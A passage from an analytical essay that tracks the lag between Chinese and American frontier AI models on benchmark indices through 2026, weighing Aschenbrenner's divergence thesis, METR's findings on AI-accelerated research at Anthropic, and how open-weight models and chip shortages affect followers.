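The lag was 14 months when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, and about four months when R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025. By late 2025 it had grown to seven to eight months, the time Chinese developers took to match o3. In 2026 it has been about three to eight months on most tests, and shorter still on the Artificial Analysis index when K3 came out.

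The lag seemed to be compounding during 2025, growing from 4.3 months in January to about 7.5 at the start of December. At that rate it would have passed 11 months by July 2026, but Kimi K3 came out that month 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the same index. Held-out tests show longer lags but no continued growth either. CAISI's estimates fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, partly because CAISI changed the tests.

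The evidence for a shrinking lag comes mostly from GPT-4. The average lag on the ECI fell from about ten months to four after Chinese developers matched that exceptional model, but rose to six in 2026.

The measurements since mid-2024 best fit a roughly steady lag of about half a year, with swings of two or three months either way. In the equation, the lag stays the same if *b* remains a fixed share of *a*. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capability has stayed about the same because the gap in the two countries' total computing power has too. The guess is weak, since developers rarely disclose their total computing power. Epoch also expects the chip gap to widen in the next few years as American companies build data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

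The evidence for a steady lag is also weak. The whole series depends on only a handful of Chinese releases, and each measured lag can be off by a couple of months. The measurements can rule out a lag that doubled every year, but they can't distinguish between a lag that grew from five months to seven over two years and one that stayed at six.

They also leave out leads that have not ended. At the end of August 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was still almost four points below the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If scaling01's forecast of 11 months to match it is right, that will be the longest lag since GPT-4.

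### The same lag, but more points

Progress at the American frontier has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score among non-reasoning models rose by about six points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score overall rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Epoch AI estimated a smaller acceleration, of 90%, starting in April 2024, when it included models from before 2023. It also cited a similar change in METR's measurements of task length, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, but all three estimates place it in 2024.

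Since then, the same lag in months has meant a larger gap in score. Seven months of progress was 3.5 points at the old pace and is about eight points at the new one. The table shows the actual gaps on Epoch's September 2026 scores and converts them to months at six points a year for June 2024 and 14 points a year for later dates.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Score gap | Gap in months of American progress |
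|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Qwen2-72B, 125.3 | 4.7 points | 9 |
| End of January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 points | 2.5 |
| Mid-December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 points | 7 |
| End of July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 points | 4 |

Between June 2024 and December 2025, the gap grew by more than 80% in points but shrank from about nine months to seven. Tang Jie of Z.ai, quoted in Epoch's April 2026 newsletter, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. His remark fits the gap in points over this period, but not the gap in months.

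The score gap has not grown over the whole period, though. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model, Yi-34B, by 9.2 points, a larger gap than any in the table.

The equation helps show what Chinese developers must have done. With *a* = 6, *b* = 3 and the same *k*, the lag is again seven months. If the American pace had then risen to 14 in September 2024 while *b* and *k* stayed the same, the gap would have been 9.6 points in mid-December 2025 and 10.9 points in mid-July 2026. The December figure is close to the real gap of 8.6, given the errors in the scores, but the July figure is about twice the real gap of 5.2.

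So Chinese developers probably sped up too, either by doing their own research faster or by copying faster. Their best score rose by 32 points from June 2024 to July 2026, or about 15 points a year. This makes sense if reasoning models caused the speed-up, because DeepSeek needed only four months to produce one. Both countries shared most of the benefit.

The divergence that Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared two years later. The American lead was 4.7 points in the month he published and 5.2 points in July 2026. This doesn't quite refute him, because he made an exception for leaked secrets. The scores can't show whether American secrets leaked, were easy to rediscover, or mattered less than he thought. DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered much of the method behind reasoning models on its own.

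In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert was also surprised that the best closed models had not pulled away from open ones, given how much more computing power the closed models' developers had. He still expected American companies to draw clearly ahead, for reasons that do not require AI to do research. Developers increasingly improve their models by learning from customers who use them for real work, and closed models have an advantage with such customers. He also expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later.

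Kokotajlo's review lists similar effects among the factors that could lengthen a lead, since a project known to be ahead attracts users, staff and investors. These effects already existed in 2024 and 2025, but they were too weak, or copying was too effective, for the lag to grow steadily.

### AI had barely begun to do the research

The strongest objection to using this record against Aschenbrenner is that it ends too early. He expects a lead of months to become decisive when AI automates AI research. People did nearly all AI research from 2023 to 2025, so the lag in those years mainly shows how fast one group of human researchers can follow another. The speed-up of late 2024 doesn't test his claim either, because it came with a new way of training models.

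Even in April 2026, Epoch's newsletter described AI's contribution to AI research as perhaps "noticeable but not game-changing", but predicted that this would change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers, so their lead in capability could grow even if their lead in computing power did not.

The first sign of a larger effect appeared soon afterwards. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI was already speeding up AI research substantially. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

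Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

This is the best evidence so far that being ahead can speed up a developer's own progress. But it covers only one company and only tasks with clear goals, which are the easiest for AI to learn and for testers to measure. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. If that is right, Anthropic has begun to keep secret the kind of knowledge that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect,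 and *k* may fall as a result.

Progress among released frontier models had not sped up again by summer 2026. The best ECI score rose at 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and at 15.0 from then until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Epoch's trend line ends there, so it can't show any acceleration in models released that autumn.

Anthropic's trend may be steeper. scaling01 put it at 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot. If Anthropic and Z.ai kept improving at those rates, Z.ai would fall four months further behind every year. But the Anthropic figure depends on his estimated score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not tested. Without that model, Anthropic's rate is 18.1 points a year, and Z.ai would fall only a little over one month further behind every year.

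No published lag has clearly lengthened since METR's finding. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about as far behind on the Artificial Analysis index as K3 had been in July. That index gives heavy weight to agent tasks, so a lead in other kinds of work might not show up on it. It is also too soon to expect a change. Under the equation, if the American pace doubled in October 2026, the lag would not exceed seven months until the summer of 2027.

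### Followers can use AI researchers too

AI that speeds up research can help the follower as well as the leader. Kimi K3 was already strong at writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. scaling01 reports that K3 and Claude Fable 5 were the two best models on KernelBench, a test of this skill. Researchers need new kernels to try out new model designs efficiently, and faster kernels let them run more experiments on the same chips, which is especially valuable to developers who are short of chips.

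Because Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights, other Chinese developers can use the model without an American company's permission. DeepSeek could use it as a research assistant even if Anthropic closed the accounts of Chinese customers or kept its best model to itself. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research, but Chinese developers will not need to steal one if open-weight models become that capable a few months after closed ones.

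Chinese researchers would still get AI assistance later than the Americans. On the ECI, K3 was about as capable as the American models of five months earlier, so those using it in July had roughly the assistance that Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff had in February, or earlier, since those companies use their models before release. If the follower gets the same boost after the same delay, the lag in months stays the same, but the leader may advance further in those months than it used to in years.

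A shortage of chips could prevent Chinese developers from getting the same boost. Running AI researchers and testing their ideas both take computing power. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally large model and test about a tenth as many ideas. The supply of human researchers limits both sides today, and American companies don't have ten times as many. As AI takes over more of the work, the gap in research effort could move closer to the gap in chips. Chinese developers' own progress would then fall further below half of the American rate, and the lag would grow even if they copied as quickly as before.
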